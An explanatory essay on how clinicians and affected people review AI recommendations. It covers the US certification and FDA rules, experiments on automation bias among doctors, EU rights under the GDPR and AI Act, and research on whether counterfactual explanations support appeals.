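Developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply. They could put the information on the screen, or behind a button or a link.

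These facts describe the tool, not the individual recommendation. A doctor could learn that the developer trained the model on patients under 65, which is a reason to doubt its advice about a 74-year-old woman, but not why it recommended nitrofurantoin for her. Doctors also need to read the attributes only once, or again when the tool changes, so few clicks would not prove them useless. The attributes may be most useful to the committee that decides whether the hospital should buy the tool.

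*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a rule proposed by the federal health-technology office (ASTP/ONC) on 29 December 2025, would withdraw the requirement. It would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One of the revisions would delete what ASTP/ONC calls the AI "model card" requirements. The office says it aims to reduce burden and cost for developers and healthcare providers. In August 2026 its website still described the rule as proposed, so the requirement had not yet been withdrawn.

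If it is removed, the FDA's test will preserve part of it, since developers who want the exemption will still have a reason to describe their data and validation. But the FDA's recommendations are not binding, and they protect a hospital only when the developer is seeking that exemption. A hospital could also demand the information in its contracts, which is easier for a large hospital chain than for a rural clinic.

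### Whether clinicians carry out the review

Both US rules assume that clinicians will use the information when it matters. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) examined this assumption in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* by tracking the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite. Each doctor made a prescribing decision, saw an AI's recommendation with several kinds of explanation, and decided again.

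The doctors paid significantly more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was odd. They did not pay appreciably more attention to the explanations. Their ratings of how useful an explanation was also did not match the attention they gave it, which is another reason to distrust surveys on this subject.

An experienced doctor can ignore the explanation and still carry out a fully independent review, for example by comparing a dangerous dose with the patient's blood pressure and rejecting it. But the result suggests that the explanation contributed little to the review.

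In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested how AI predictions and explanations affected clinicians' diagnoses. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to identify the cause. The researchers had deliberately biased the model behind some of the AI's predictions. The explanations highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

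| Advice | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained about two of the eleven points they lost when using the biased model, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The AI would fail the FDA's first criterion because it analysed X-rays. Clinicians may have less difficulty with software that quotes a guideline, since a passage of text is easier to check than a coloured patch on an image.

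Doctors can compare a language model's written advice with the case in front of them, but they can still be misled. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others.

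The comparison group received good advice on those three cases, so the gap reflects both the harm of bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Some doctors may have scored lower because they lacked that help, even if the errors didn't mislead them. The model, GPT-4o, is also more than two years old. A better model would make fewer errors, but doctors who rarely see errors may become less likely to check for them.

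In the eye-tracking and X-ray experiments, the explanations were already on the screen, so the results can't show how often clinicians would choose to open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, members of the public opened links for only about a quarter of the answers, but doctors may behave differently.

Hospitals could find out by logging clicks and comparing them with overrides of right and wrong recommendations. Regulators would learn much more about independent review from this evidence than from the label's text.

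### Rights of affected persons in the EU

The patient with the bladder infection has no role in the FDA's test. European law gives some rights to people in her position, but it gives more to people refused a loan by a computer.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person has consented, but the person can then obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

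The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to exclude decision support, in which a person decides. The Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The affected person's rights can therefore depend on how much the user relies on the system's output. Applicants have a good argument that the score was the decision if loan officers follow nearly every score, but Article 22 may not apply if the officers really weigh the score against other evidence. An applicant will rarely know how often officers follow the scores, because the lender holds that data.

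In C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what a person can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that this means explaining, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every computational step is enough.

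"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. A plausible account that a language model wrote after the refusal would meet this requirement only if it also happened to be accurate. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly what a counterfactual explanation does. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

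The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds two provisions. Article 14 protects people indirectly, by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the users overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. Like the FDA's fourth criterion, Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, and the experiments with doctors raise the same doubt about whether oversight will happen.

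Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation makes based on output from certain high-risk systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

| Provision | Who can use it | What it provides |
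|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same person | An explanation of the logic actually applied |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Those who oversee a high-risk system | A design that lets them understand and override it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a listed system | An explanation of the system's role and the decision |

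Article 86 has the advantage of covering decisions in which a person took part. But it gives no right to a new decision, and it applies only to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those for credit scoring, recruitment, emergency triage and assisting judges. Most medical AI counts as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, not because Annex III lists it. So the woman with the bladder infection would probably have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the nitrofurantoin recommendation.

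The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with the duties for the systems in Annex III. The 2026 amendment moved those duties to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Article 14 and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

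If the final amendment kept that structure, Article 86 itself has applied since August 2026. A lender could still argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027, so the right covers no systems before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists. Until a court settles the point, someone refused a loan would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

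### An explanation that gives no ground for appeal

Even with a perfectly faithful explanation, the applicant may be unable to show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) illustrate this in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* with a model they trained on German credit data.

The model refused a loan to an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks. According to the counterfactual explanation, it would have approved a request for 1,382. Nobody thinks that borrowing 38 marks more makes a person a safer borrower, so either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 must be a mistake. The bank can accept that the model is inconsistent and reply that the model should have refused both requests.

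The explanation therefore shows that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, but not necessarily in her case. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this can happen with a simple model. For example, a bank might want to lend only to people who are at least 50% likely to repay. Its faulty model refuses an applicant whose chance is 20% but would approve one whose chance is slightly over 25%. The first applicant can correctly point to the second as proof that the model is wrong, but her own refusal is still correct. The researchers reach similar conclusions about two other kinds of explanation, including a form of feature attribution.

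The credit example is extreme. Freiesleben and colleagues chose the refused applicant whose result flipped with the smallest change, and their model was right only 68% of the time. Approving everyone would have been right more often, because 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks. A better model would produce fewer absurd results, but the logical point does not depend on how common they are.

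Huang and Grote (2026) are somewhat more hopeful in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, largely because they set a lower standard for explanations. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, and require only the first. The 38 marks would not justify giving the applicant a loan, but they could well justify having a person look at the application, which would take the bank a few minutes.

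Some counterfactuals are powerful even by the higher standard. If a rejected job applicant learns that she would have gotten an interview if she had been white, with everything else the same, she hardly needs more to challenge the decision. But the program that searches for the smallest change may instead report that she needed another year of experience. Both statements can be true, and an employer who can choose between them has an obvious reason to disclose the second.

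Disclosing everything is impractical because suspect features need to be tested in combination as well as separately. A model might treat white women and black men fairly and still reject a black woman because of her combination of race and sex, so testing race and sex separately could miss the discrimination. If each suspect feature has one alternative value, three features give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

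Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected persons put their own questions to the model. A person who suspects that a personality test counted against him could ask about that test, instead of receiving the explanation the company selected. The number of questions would have to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Since many people would not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest case workers who understand the law and the model, though they accept that this would be expensive.

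One of their invented cases shows why help may be necessary. A model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and it would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. The reasoning is plausible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the reasoning does not apply to him. He can use the counterfactual as a ground for review only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected.

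Their analysis assumes that a computer makes the decision alone. In decision support, a loan officer may tell an applicant who proves that the recommendation was flawed that he would have refused her anyway. She would then need an account of his reasoning as well as the model's.

### Evidence that bears on the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision by the organisation's own standards.

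The first is a wrong fact, such as a repaid car loan that is still on the applicant's file. If the model approves her once the bank corrects the file, the refusal no longer has a basis. She needs to see her data to find such errors, and to rerun the model with the right figures to know whether they mattered. Huang and Grote agree that inspecting the record is a better way to find clerical errors than relying on a counterfactual to mention the faulty entry.

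The second is disagreement between equally good models. A bank usually trains a model by making some arbitrary choices, and different choices would have produced a model that performs just as well overall but treats some applicants differently. Suppose the bank trains ten such models and seven of them refuse her. If the refusal is right, three of the ten are wrong about her, and if it is wrong, seven are. So a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong in her case:

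*chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)*

This is a good reason to review the refusal, but it seems too weak to justify a reversal by itself, because most of the models still recommend refusal. Even if all ten models agreed, the refusal could be wrong, because they were trained on the same data and could share its faults.

The third kind is a relevant fact that was not in the model's input. If a program flags a student's exam for cheating, she can produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Cheating may be the best conclusion from the exam answers alone, but the notes and drafts change what it is reasonable to believe. The affected person has to persuade someone that the new fact matters, because the model has no input for it.

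Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three. The right to express a point of view fits the third kind best. Their claim that people can demand the results of alternative models is more speculative, and banks would object to the cost. The claim also goes further than C-203/22, in which the Court thought a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation. The two positions are compatible if we treat their purposes as separate, because an explanation can satisfy the right to information without giving the person grounds to appeal.

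### Fewer appeals after an explanation

An explanation can also make people less inclined to appeal. In one study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Their average intention to appeal on a seven-point scale was 5.26 without an explanation and either 4.46 or 4.33 with one, depending on the version.

People may have felt fairly treated. Someone who understands why they lost may accept the result and avoid the cost of a hopeless appeal. Alternatively, the explanation may have made the ruling look sounder than it was. GPT-4's rationales had a similar effect on the MIT Solve screeners, who followed its advice more often without making better decisions.

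An average can't show which reading is right, because the effect depends on who stops appealing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court makes 1,000 rulings and 100 are wrong. In both cases with explanations below, appeals fall from 600 to 420.

| | No explanation | Explanations deter mainly weak appeals | Explanations deter sound appeals too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 540 | 360 | 400 |
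| Appeals against wrong rulings | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Total appeals | 600 | 420 | 420 |
| Share of appeals that are justified | 10% | 14% | 5% |

In the middle column, the explanations save 180 people a pointless appeal, and no error goes undetected. In the last column, 40 people who should have appealed do not, and the court never learns that it treated them wrongly. An experiment could distinguish these cases by giving some participants a sound ruling and others a flawed one, with a flaw that a careful reader could find, then comparing how much the explanation reduces appeals in each group.

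The participants were also only imagining a ruling, and intentions are a rough guide to behaviour. A real litigant faces fees and a deadline, and may have a lawyer who reads the explanation more sceptically than the client does. But a real litigant also has something to lose, and a convincing explanation might not reconcile a parent to losing custody of a child.

On this evidence alone, a court should not treat fewer appeals as proof of fairer treatment. It could track the share of appeals that succeed after it introduces explanations. If the share rises while the total falls, the explanations are probably discouraging weak appeals. If both fall, the court should suspect that people with good cases are giving up. This test works only if appeal judges can recognise errors, which they may be less likely to do after reading the same persuasive explanation.
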